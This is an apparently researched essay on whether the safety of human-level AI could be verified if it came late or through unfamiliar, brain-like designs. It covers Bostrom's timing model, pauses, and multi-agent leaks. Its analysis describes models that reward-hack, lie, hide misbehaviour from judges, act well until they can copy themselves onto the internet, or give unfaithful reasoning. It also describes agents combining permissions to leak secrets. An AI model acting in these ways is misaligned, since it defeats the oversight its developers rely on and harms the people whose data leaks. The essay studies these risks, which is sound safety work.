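The contrast between imitation and reward has blurred as developers have given language models more reinforcement learning. Much of it now rewards answers that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. In 2025 Byrnes expected this training to increase the share of treacherous behaviour, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. He also cited reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated much more than earlier ones.

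A year later, Byrnes argued that imitation still accounted for most of what language models could do. A model learns something from every token when it is trained to predict text, but in reinforcement learning it may have to write a long answer to receive a single score. Byrnes had seen a guess that reinforcement learning takes up 20 per cent of training computation, and he thought it might be over half. He estimated that even at half, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information the model gains.

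Byrnes also cites three papers in which models without this training came close to models that had it. In one, the model without it could generally solve the same problems if it had up to about a thousand attempts. In the other two, researchers got comparable results by sampling answers more cleverly, or by making random changes to a model's weights and taking a majority vote. Byrnes cautions that all three papers are out of date and used openly available models, not the most advanced ones.

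A fourth paper reported the opposite, that reinforcement learning had produced solutions the original model could not find at all. Byrnes was not convinced, because becoming more reliable at steps a model can already take can look like a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will succeed about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem about 36 per cent of the time.

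One commenter objected that counting information is a poor way to judge safety. A model needs a lot of information to remember which pastry each bakery is known for, but its goals and general ways of reasoning might take up very little. Reinforcement learning could therefore change what matters most while adding little information. Byrnes agreed with much of this but replied that learning from text also gives a model goal-like habits. He could not derive a limit on how quickly reinforcement learning reduces a model's niceness. He also acknowledged that if a comparatively small amount of it already causes obvious problems, that is a bad sign for models that will get more.

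Byrnes also cites the readability of the chain of thought as evidence that models learn mostly by imitation. Reward usually doesn't depend on whether reasoning is readable, so if models had learned mostly from reward, he would expect the text to drift towards gibberish. Another commenter pointed out that reasoning can stay readable while becoming compressed, incomplete or unfaithful to what the model is really doing. OpenAI sometimes found unfaithful reasoning when it tested Astra.

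These changes make part of Byrnes's argument relevant to the expected route too. In *Foom & Doom 2* he says that if language models reach human level, it will probably be because developers have removed the features that now make them relatively safe. A commenter saw an advantage in this path, because as developers gradually add reinforcement learning and lasting memory to language models, safety researchers can practise on systems that have most of the dangerous ingredients. The commenter still found the last step frightening, because it would combine all the ingredients for the first time.

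### Why rewarding good conduct may not be enough

A brain-like system gets its desires from its reward function, so it would be prone to the same failure as Russell and colleagues' robot vacuum cleaner. Byrnes recalls a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Language models tend to interpret requests sensibly because they have learned how people respond to them. A brain-like system might know what its designers meant, but it would have learned to want whatever their code rewarded.

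The designers could instead use a judge to give the reward, such as a network trained on examples of good and bad conduct or a language model that applies written principles. Byrnes objects that a judge can penalise only the misconduct it detects. An agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving without getting caught, and in the second case it also keeps whatever it gained. Byrnes therefore expects the agent to learn not to get caught.

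Training a language model on people's preferences involves the same ambiguity, but the reward only adjusts behaviour the model already has. If developers train too hard on that reward, the model may just repeat one meaningless word. In a brain-like system, reward has to create the behaviour. Byrnes argues that light training would leave such a system unable to do anything useful, and that training strong enough to make it capable would also be strong enough for it to exploit flaws in the judge.

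One commenter replied that it's easier to judge an action than to come up with it, that the judge could be as capable as the agent, and that spam filters already work well against people trying to get past them. Another noted that Anthropic's Claude 4 exploited flaws in its training tasks much less often than Claude 3.7, after the company worked on the problem. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct cheating they can see, but he worries about an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to do something irreversible, such as copying itself onto the internet. Correction would come too late, because the reward function scores a plan only after the agent has carried it out. He thinks testers should offer the agent fake opportunities to misbehave, but as a "sanity-check" rather than the main plan. A judge that could reason as well as the agent would have to be a trustworthy human-level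 AI, which nobody yet knows how to build.

Even a perfect reward function would leave some risk, because the agent chooses between plans with its learned value function, which can be wrong about an unfamiliar plan. Byrnes thinks language model researchers worry about this too much, since an agent that keeps learning can correct most errors as soon as it acts on them. This doesn't work for actions that are irreversible, or for experiences that the agent deliberately avoids, as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug for fear of coming to want it.

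Byrnes nevertheless believes the problem has a solution. Evolution shaped human behaviour indirectly, through drives that then shaped each person during life, whereas AI designers can write the drives themselves. He thinks the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, so a good reward function might be fairly short. He expects it to be what he calls "non-behaviorist", meaning it would respond to the agent's thoughts as well as its visible actions. Such a function could in principle penalise a hidden plan before the agent acted on it. When a commenter doubted that programmers could specify anything as complex as human values, Byrnes replied that much of the complexity comes from learning during life, which the AI could also do. He is still trying to work out what the code should be.

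### A system that keeps learning

A language model with fixed weights learns nothing from its conversations with users, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to change its weights constantly as it works things out.

He compares this to science, where researchers generate ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them, and each new textbook leaves out what turned out to be wrong. In mid-2025 he thought language models could build up knowledge like this only during training or within the limited text they could take in at once. A system that did it continually could go far beyond what people know, but it would also differ more and more from the system its developers had tested.

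Test results would go out of date as the system kept learning. A system might fail to design a weapon during a test and work out how to do it a month later, which Byrnes notes makes it hard to establish what such a system can do. The kind of safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, in which the system lacks the ability to cause serious harm, would hold only until the system acquired that ability. The system's motives could also change. As it learned new concepts, it would think of new actions and might come to see its goals differently. Byrnes thinks that even a system with good intentions when tested would in effect become a different system as it ran.

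Language models may acquire a limited form of continual learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as managing the text a model sees. One forum post, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, predicts that models' own notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Such notes would be easier to check than changes to a model's weights, because reviewers could read them and developers could test the same network with different notes.

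In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation alone will not produce the deeper kind of continual learning. In his view, if a language model did learn continually, the ability would come from separate code that gathered new data and repeatedly retrained the model. Some people at Anthropic are more optimistic about language models. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports in *Teaching AI to learn* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If they are right, developers will have to deal with systems that keep changing even if nobody builds a brain-like one.

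### Oversight by weaker AI

One common proposal is to have a weaker AI that people trust supervise a stronger one that they don't. Byrnes doubts that this would work for brain-like systems, partly because it requires a trustworthy AI to begin with, and he does not know how to make even a weak brain-like system trustworthy. In mid-2025, he considered language models basically fine as overseers, but not capable enough to make a huge difference. By 2026 he was discussing new mathematical results from language models, but he still believed that people could figure things out in ways that these models never would.

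Byrnes's main objection concerns what the stronger system learns on the job. Suppose it spends six months planning a new company. Its final decisions all draw on what it has learned about the market, the staff and its own earlier mistakes. A weaker system checking a single decision lacks this background and can't tell whether the decision is good. Developers often hope to save effort by checking perhaps one decision in a thousand. Byrnes argues that this would be hardly any easier than checking all of them, since the weaker system would have to repeat the whole project up to the decision it was checking.

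The overseer could study alongside the stronger system, but if new ideas can change the stronger system's motives, they could also change the overseer's. Byrnes says he would gradually stop trusting an overseer that had to learn everything the stronger system had learned.

His example is most convincing when the overseer has to judge whether a strategy is wise. An overseer needs much less background to notice that the system has copied its own weights to an outside server or paid money into an account that nobody authorised. Overseers can therefore still check some safety rules even when they can't judge the quality of the work. Greenblatt is more optimistic about existing techniques in general. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, he said that training on human preferences, interpretability and control (safeguards meant to work even if the AI is trying to get round them) could transfer straightforwardly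 to systems like MuZero. Developers could apply all three, but Byrnes objects that a system which responds well to training on preferences may only have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

### How much time there would be for testing

Byrnes expects testers to have very little time, because he thinks a brain-like system would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. Language models became useful early by copying what people already knew, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as self-taught Go programs did. Byrnes thinks that once its learning method was good enough to reach human-level understanding, a little more research and a longer training run would take it well beyond that level.

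He estimates that this last stretch would take zero to thirty person-years of research, spread over zero to two years. By contrast, he says the AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years to cross the same gap with language models. At the short end of his estimate, one training run of a couple of weeks could take the system from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence. He also guesses that the system might need only about the computing power of one gaming graphics card, in which case tens of thousands of groups could train such a system.

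Developers would then not have the years of small failures in ordinary use that have helped OpenAI improve its tests. A group far ahead of the others could slow down to run more checks, but only if it kept its method secret, and Byrnes thinks this would realistically gain months rather than years. He concludes that researchers need to prepare their safety methods and testing procedures while the new approach still looks like a toy.

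Greenblatt expects a slower and more visible transition. He thinks the early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, so companies would first run them in large data centres. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also draws a different lesson from board games, where programs took years to get through the human range at chess and Go. He estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play at Go takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

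Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on, say, twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution found them through small changes that were each useful, the commenter argued, so a system with only some of them should also be worth something. A third commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine through many working versions, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might find that nothing ran until the last piece was in place. Byrnes answered that partial systems might well work, but would attract little attention while language models could do everything they did.

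Both sides therefore agree that weaker versions would come first, but disagree about how long these would last and whether anyone would take them seriously. Safety researchers could study an obscure prototype before any system was commercially useful, if they knew the prototype mattered. But Byrnes thinks he is held back by not having an idea of what to reward, rather than by the lack of a slightly less than human system to experiment on. He thinks more time with prototypes would not necessarily give him that idea.

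### More dangerous or harder to check?

Byrnes claims that brain-like systems would be more dangerous than language models, because reward would tend to make them ruthless and deceptive. He also claims that developers would find it harder to establish whether a particular system was safe. People can accept either claim without accepting the other.

A system that openly attacks other computers in every test is dangerous but easy to assess, because its developers know enough to keep it switched off. A safe system can be very hard to assess. Suppose Byrnes found the right reward function and built a system that really cared about people. In ordinary tests, it would behave just like a system that was pretending to care. Its developers would need other evidence before they could justify relying on it, and that evidence would soon go out of date if the system kept learning.

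In one respect, a brain-like system could be easier to check. Reviewers could read a reward function a few hundred lines long and see what the designers had chosen to reinforce, which they can't do for a language model trained on trillions of words. They would still need to know what the system had learned from those rewards, and formal results about reward-maximising agents might partly help with that. The more dangerous people expect a new system to be, the more evidence they should want before using it. If Byrnes is right on both counts, developers would need much stronger evidence than they now require for language models and would have fewer ways to get it.

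## Does a later arrival make safety harder or easier to check?

In *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025), the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth argued that human-level AI was probably decades away. A reader hoped he was right because "We might be ready by then", and Wyeth replied that he hoped so too. The extra time would help if researchers spent it studying the kind of system that eventually arrives. But the longer human-level AI takes, the more likely it is that language models fell short and something else replaced them.

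### What a delay suggests about the design

Developers put far more money and computing power into language models than into any rival approach. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on Wyeth's essay, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and that a training system of 2028 could perform about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>, more than 2,000 times as many. He argued that if scaling produces major advances, it will probably do so within the next few years. If it doesn't, he expects progress to be slower in the 2030s unless someone has new ideas.

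A made-up example shows how strong this inference can be. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that language models can reach human level. If language models can, there is a 90 per cent chance that they reach it by 2040. If they can't, there is a 30 per cent chance that another method reaches it by then. If 2040 passes without human-level AI, the probability that language models can reach it falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.28), or about 18 per cent.

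The inference is much weaker if something else caused the delay. A long international pause or a shortage of chips would hold back every method. Suppose it left language models a 20 per cent chance of reaching human level by 2040, even if they were capable of it, and other methods a 10 per cent chance. The same calculation then gives 57 per cent, slightly lower than at the start. Such a delay is weak evidence about whether language models can reach human level, so a late system could still be one.

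If language models fall short, their replacement may be harder to interpret. The AI safety writer who expects recurrent networks to take over thinks this will happen only once ordinary transformers stop improving, because recurrent networks are hard to get working. The writer thinks they might even be so hard to get working that AI never reaches the feared level of ability.

The replacement would not necessarily be less readable. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, expects human-level AI to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. If that other part were explicit rules, it might be easier to check than a present-day network. But developers would choose a replacement because it worked where language models had failed, and they could easily accept a less readable design to get that result.

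### Cheaper computing

A delay would also give computing more time to get cheaper. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million after ten years and about $1 million after twenty. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate. After ten years, the run would still cost about $99 million if each doubling took three years, but just under $10 million if it took eighteen months.

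A computing overhang exists when much more computing power is available than existing methods can use well. Someone who then finds a better method can run it at large scale almost immediately. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander points out that developers spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT scaling up. He thinks that if someone invented a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

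The danger also depends on how much a new method gains from extra computing. Greenblatt estimates that language models improve by about one standard deviation of human performance for every tenfold increase in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. He can easily imagine four to six standard deviations for human-level AI built with a new method. At those rates, a 32-fold increase would improve a language model by about 1.5 standard deviations and the new system by six to nine. That increase could take the new system through the whole human range, which Greenblatt thinks would happen in months or perhaps weeks.

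Cheaper computing would also let more groups use the method. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to pause for extra tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead today is only a few months. If hundreds of groups could afford the decisive training run, the most careful of them could do little to delay the others, and inspectors would have to visit hundreds of sites.

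Safety researchers would benefit from lower prices too. University groups could train their own copies of a new system, including deliberately misaligned ones, and compare them. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system might need only one gaming graphics card, tens of thousands of groups already have enough computing power, so a delay would do little to worsen the problem of how many groups have it.

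### What researchers could do with more time

In an online exchange about slowing AI down, Byrnes used "endgame safety" to mean safety work that has to wait until people have powerful algorithms. He said he would not be too surprised if it made up 90 per cent of all useful hours of safety work. He thought this work would be a frantic rush whether it began in five years or fifty, but that a longer wait would leave more time for everything else, including conceptual problems that can take years to sort out and teaching more AI researchers about the risks.

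Byrnes's opponent in the exchange doubted that preparation makes much difference. The opponent argued that the first versions of nearly every technology had crippling and often lethal flaws, whether people had researched it for decades or rushed it out, and that engineers learn an immense amount by building something. Byrnes answered that Enrico Fermi thought of control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor, and that they worked as designed. The opponent replied that getting from the idea to a working rod probably took more than 99 per cent of the effort.

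Fermi knew what kind of machine he was going to build and could calculate how it would behave, an advantage that safety researchers may lack. Byrnes compares AI safety to an earlier stage, in which Fermi has thought of using a neutron-absorbing rod but knows of no material that absorbs neutrons. It doesn't help him if another company learns to purify uranium in the meantime, because he already has a clear problem and only needs time to work on it.

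Institutions also take time to build. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators would report incidents and check both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei cites the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. This right of access would still apply if the company switched to a different learning method, though the evaluators would still need to know what to look for.

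A later arrival might make people more willing to wait for safer AI. Bostrom notes that medical advances are more plausible if human-level AI takes several decades. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait fifty years for safer AI with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring now. Developers would then have less reason to rush out a promising but poorly understood system in the hope of medical cures.

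### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. He is concerned because AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for more reliable operations, alignment with human values, interpretability, and testing.

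He thinks extra time is more valuable at some stages than at others. When people called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for one because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This argument depends on the dangerous systems closely resembling today's. If they use another learning method, an extra year of studying language models could teach researchers little about aligning such systems.

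Others who expect powerful AI soon want a much longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take "many years of slowdown". He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the delay he wants, so he thinks such a delay would probably require an international agreement.

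The measures now under discussion would gain less time than either man wants. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout the transition. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they show that delaying one step can delay the final result by much less.

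In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. They disagree about how much each extra year would improve safety, the central quantity in Bostrom's model.

### Bostrom's timing model

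Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. A later operation may be safer, but the patient might die while waiting. He considers only people now alive, and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is built and all goes well. Under those assumptions, launching immediately gives them a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

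The more realistic choice is when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe is p₀ at the start, and safety research reduces it by a fraction g each year. Setting r = −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is:

P(t) = p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>

A longer wait reduces P(t), but more people die before they can benefit. The launch time that gives the most expected years of life is:

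t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Long delays make sense only when safety research moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is extremely high. Waiting leads to deaths and improves safety little when research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

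Many people would find some of the risks in the last column unacceptable. They follow from Bostrom's choice to count only the life-years of people alive today in this paper. He notes that, as he showed in 2003, very long delays could in theory be best if future generations also count and delay lowers the risk of extinction. Someone who counts future generations can accept his formula for how risk declines and still reject his launch dates.

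In a more detailed version of the model, the rate of safety progress depends on whether the system exists yet. Before it exists, researchers can study its predecessors and develop theory, but they don't know the exact algorithms, which limits what they can test or verify. Bostrom expects moderate progress in this phase. Once the system exists, he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. He therefore often favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

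This version supports the view that evidence about a new design could accumulate quickly after it appears, but the early burst of progress is an assumption of the model. Researchers could apply their existing tools to a new kind of language model on the first day, but with an unfamiliar system they might spend the most valuable months working out which tools to build.

Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its true risk. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes such a test 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent. A single pass therefore shifts the odds towards the safer system by a factor of only 1.125. Even ten passes would shift them by a factor of only about 3.2, if the tests were independent and neither risk changed. Bostrom says tests like these are better at picking out clearly terrible systems than at measuring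 moderate risks. They would be even less useful for a system that could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when researchers have the real system to study. Work may move to secret projects or less careful developers. A national security exemption could push the work into military programmes, where outsiders see less and safety research may be less competent. Companies may also put their effort into paperwork that doesn't reduce the real risks.

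A pause could also create a computing overhang. If it stops the training of large models while hardware and algorithms keep improving, AI capabilities may jump when the pause ends. Bostrom thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until people could run a dangerous system on consumer hardware, and no government could control that.

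A deliberate pause could therefore end with the same problem as a failed research programme if a much better algorithm appeared while no one was allowed to train large systems with it. A pause would be safer in this respect if researchers could keep testing and inspecting current language models while developers held back from training more capable ones.

### Will the research carry over?

In Bostrom's formula, g measures how quickly research reduces the risk from the system that people eventually launch. Safety improvements to language models count in full only if that system is a language model. Suppose, again for illustration, that safety research reduces the risk from language models by 5 per cent a year, but reduces the risk from their eventual replacement by only 1 per cent a year. After twenty years, a starting risk of 50 per cent would fall to about 18 per cent for a language model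 and 41 per cent for the replacement. Under Bostrom's formula, the wait would not be worthwhile at the 1 per cent rate.

The two figures would be closer if researchers worked on things that don't depend on a particular design. Mathematical results about broad classes of learning systems might apply to the replacement design, as might laws on access, incident reporting and liability. Researchers would also keep general skills, such as designing tests whose answers the system can't easily guess.

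Someone preparing for a late arrival therefore has reason to work less on the details of current models and more on general theory and institutions. Someone who expects human-level AI from language models within a few years has reason to do the opposite, because general theory might not be ready in time. The best division of effort depends partly on how likely each route is.

### How likely is a late or unfamiliar route?

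Alexander argues that human-level AI need not be far away even if language models can never reach it, contrary to what people sometimes claim. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which something that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least another t years. Its median remaining life is therefore T years, and it has a 25 per cent chance of ending within T/3 years.

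Alexander counts nine years since the transformer was invented and sixteen since modern deep learning began. The rule therefore gives a 25 per cent chance of a discovery as important as the transformer within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within about five. The median waits are nine and sixteen years. These estimates are why he thinks a new method could bring human-level AI by the early 2030s.

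Like the rule Filan used, Lindy's law uses no information about AI except how long something has lasted, and the result depends on which discoveries people count. A discovery as important as the transformer might also not be enough for human-level AI. Alexander thinks progress could be faster than Lindy's law suggests, partly because AI will help with the research. Over a longer period, Lindy's law is consistent with Filan's estimate that today's methods will probably not last until 2060.

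Safety researchers rely on some features that are newer than the transformer. Alexander dates the use of a chain of thought to 2024, so the rule gives that practice a median remaining life of two years and a 29 per cent chance of lasting another five. The rule is too crude to show that readable reasoning will disappear, but it does show that safety evidence could become outdated long before deep learning does.

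Alexander also expects laboratories not to pursue new methods as long as language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he thinks they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, then continue from the level language models had reached. Safety would be especially hard to verify after such a change, because developers would be adopting an unfamiliar design when AI was already very capable and they were under pressure to restart progress.

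One objection is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier. But he points to a few inventions that came oddly late, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples show that late discoveries are possible, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is in a field with so many researchers.

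In the comments on that essay, Greenblatt estimated that if human-level AI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65 per cent chance that language models, including those trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on practical tasks, will have been the key method. He called this view "not very well considered", but found it hard to imagine going above 90 per cent or below 30 per cent. Another commenter would move the cut-off to 2030 or 2032, arguing that by then growth in computing will have to slow and developers will be running out of new data. This commenter would take a failure of language models to automate AI research by then as strong evidence that something else was needed.

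Greenblatt estimated about a 10 per cent chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20 per cent chance of one before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He gave only about 3 per cent to Byrnes's most extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 advanced AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. For that last estimate, he assumed that no larger group gets there first and that nobody is deliberately holding progress back. By his estimates, an unfamiliar method is a serious possibility even in the near term, but a rise as sudden as the one in Byrnes's scenario is unlikely.

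Forecasts of a late arrival have not done well recently. Wyeth argued in 2025 that intelligence consists of several distinct abilities, so developers could not reach human level by improving only one of them. He suspected that language models lacked efficient and continual learning, and said they had never done anything important, such as proving a theorem anyone cared about. He thought the missing abilities would probably take decades, because 54 years had passed between the first simple neural network, the perceptron of 1958, and the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012.

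A reader asked Wyeth how he would react if a language model became the main contributor to a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics within a year. He answered that it would completely change his view if the results were true and reasonably interesting. In July 2026, when he announced a new safety organisation called AIXI Labs, he wrote that his earlier view of language models' limits had mostly failed to predict events, and that he was increasingly convinced human-level AI might come quite soon.

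His reversal is evidence against one argument for a long wait, but it does not show that language models will reach human-level AI. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, still believes they are the wrong approach, though he thinks human-level AI may use deep learning. In mid-2025, Byrnes guessed that a replacement would take 5 to 25 years, a range of 2030 to 2050 that includes both early and late arrivals. Amodei, who expects rapid progress, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet. His warning concerns dangerous abilities rather than the date of human-level AI, but it fits poorly with a wait of several decades.

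### Early or late, familiar or unfamiliar

Since timing and method can vary separately, there are four possible combinations:

| Arrival | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Language models reach human level within a few years. Existing evidence is most useful, but there is little time to improve it. | A new method succeeds soon, as Alexander thinks possible. Existing evidence is less useful, and there is little time to replace it. |
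| Late | A pause or a shortage of resources delays language models. Researchers have decades to study the right kind of system. | Language models fall short and something else replaces them. Researchers have more time, but may spend much of it on the wrong kind of system. |

The argument that safety becomes harder to verify applies only when the method is unfamiliar, whether it arrives early or late. If a familiar method arrives late, researchers could build directly on what they already know. An unfamiliar method that arrives early may be the hardest of the four combinations to check, because developers would have neither relevant experience nor time to gain it. A later arrival makes an unfamiliar method easier to check only if researchers use the extra years for work that carries over to it, and if cheaper computing still leaves them enough time to test the system once it exists.

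## What if human-level ability emerges gradually across many systems?

Human-level AI could come from a familiar learning method and still be hard to check, because the full range of human abilities might be spread across many systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this possibility "patchwork AGI". In such a patchwork, many specialised agents pass work to one another, and together they can do what none can do alone. The researchers point out that most safety methods assume one developer with one powerful system to test.

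For example, to produce a financial report, a coordinating agent asks a search agent for market news and company filings, a document agent for the revenue and income figures, and a coding agent for an analysis of the trends. It then combines the results.

They expect cost to push AI toward a patchwork of systems. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol make it easier to connect them. Agents in the patchwork might also set the goals and hire people for narrow or physical jobs. A single model might still reach human level first, but several such models would then interact and raise many of the same problems.

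### Two safe agents that leak together

Suppose a company lets one agent, the reader, open confidential files but gives it no way to contact anyone outside. Another agent, the sender, can email suppliers but can't open the files. To check that nothing confidential gets out, the company tests the reader thousands of times and also tests the sender. Neither leaks anything, because the reader has no way to send information and the sender never has any confidential information.

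The company then connects the two agents and asks them to renegotiate a contract. The agent that reads files summarises one that says a factory will close in March, and the agent that sends emails includes the summary in a message to the supplier. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions. More tests of either agent alone would not have revealed the leak, because it happens only when the two work together.

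The company could block all messages between the agents, but then they couldn't do the job. It could filter out copied text, but that would miss less direct leaks. If the sender delays orders only when the files mention a closure, a supplier who notices the pattern can infer the closure from a request for more time. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses this kind of leak in a chain of agents. Later agents can't see earlier agents' secrets, but each agent's output depends partly on its own secrets, so the final answer can still reveal something about them.

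In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested language models in 119 scenarios where an agent could combine harmless answers from several other agents. In one example, an attacker combined customer names, purchases and insurance claims to infer that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for what to ask, so their results are close to a worst case.

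When the defending agents only reasoned step by step, two of the three models tested blocked just 31 to 39 per cent of sensitive questions. When the agents also considered what the questioner might be trying to work out, all three models blocked 89 to 97 per cent, but their success rate on harmless tasks fell from between 64 and 76 per cent to between 53 and 62 per cent. In a third arrangement, the agents shared their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer. They blocked 86 to 90 per cent of sensitive questions and succeeded on 66 to 70 per cent of harmless tasks. This was a better balance, but competing companies might refuse to share their records.

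*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a small example that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In the example, neither of two agents can reach a forbidden capability alone, but together they can, because it requires two harmless capabilities at once. Inspectors who only check what each capability leads to by itself will miss the danger of combining them.

Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes two families of agents, all safe on their own, in which a pair is unsafe only if the two agents' index numbers match. A tester could try many mismatched pairs and find no problem. In the paper's simplified model, running a system of n agents for up to N<sup>n</sup> steps is still enough to determine whether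 it is safe, where N depends on the model's settings. If N were 1,000, two agents would need up to a million steps, and ten would need up to 10<sup>30</sup>.

The arrangement of the agents matters too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of language models gave very different results when the order of the agents changed, and that early judgements spread through a group whether or not they were right. Approving a list of agents would therefore provide little assurance unless the approval also covered how they were connected.

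### An old problem in computer security

Computer security researchers studied the same problem in the 1980s, for systems that handled both secret and public information. They wanted to guarantee that users without clearance could learn nothing about secret activity. One way to define this guarantee is noninterference, which means secret activity has no effect on what those users see.

Daryl McCullough extended the definition to systems whose behaviour their inputs don't fully determine. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) explain his version informally in *A General Theory of Security Properties*. If secret inputs are added to or removed from any possible run of the system, it must be possible to turn the result into another valid run by changing only the secret outputs. A user without clearance would see the same thing in both runs, and so couldn't tell which secret inputs had occurred.

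McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two components can each have this property while their combination lacks it. The trouble comes from feedback, when one component's output returns to it through another. Suppose a device receives two secret bits, H₁ and H₂, and generates a random bit R. It sends R over a secret channel and publishes:

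L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R

The symbol ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Outsiders can't see R, so they can't learn anything about the secrets from L. If we then add a component that publishes nothing and only passes R back to the device as H₂, the published bit becomes H₁ ⊕ R ⊕ R, which is H₁. Each component is secure on its own, but together they publish the secret.

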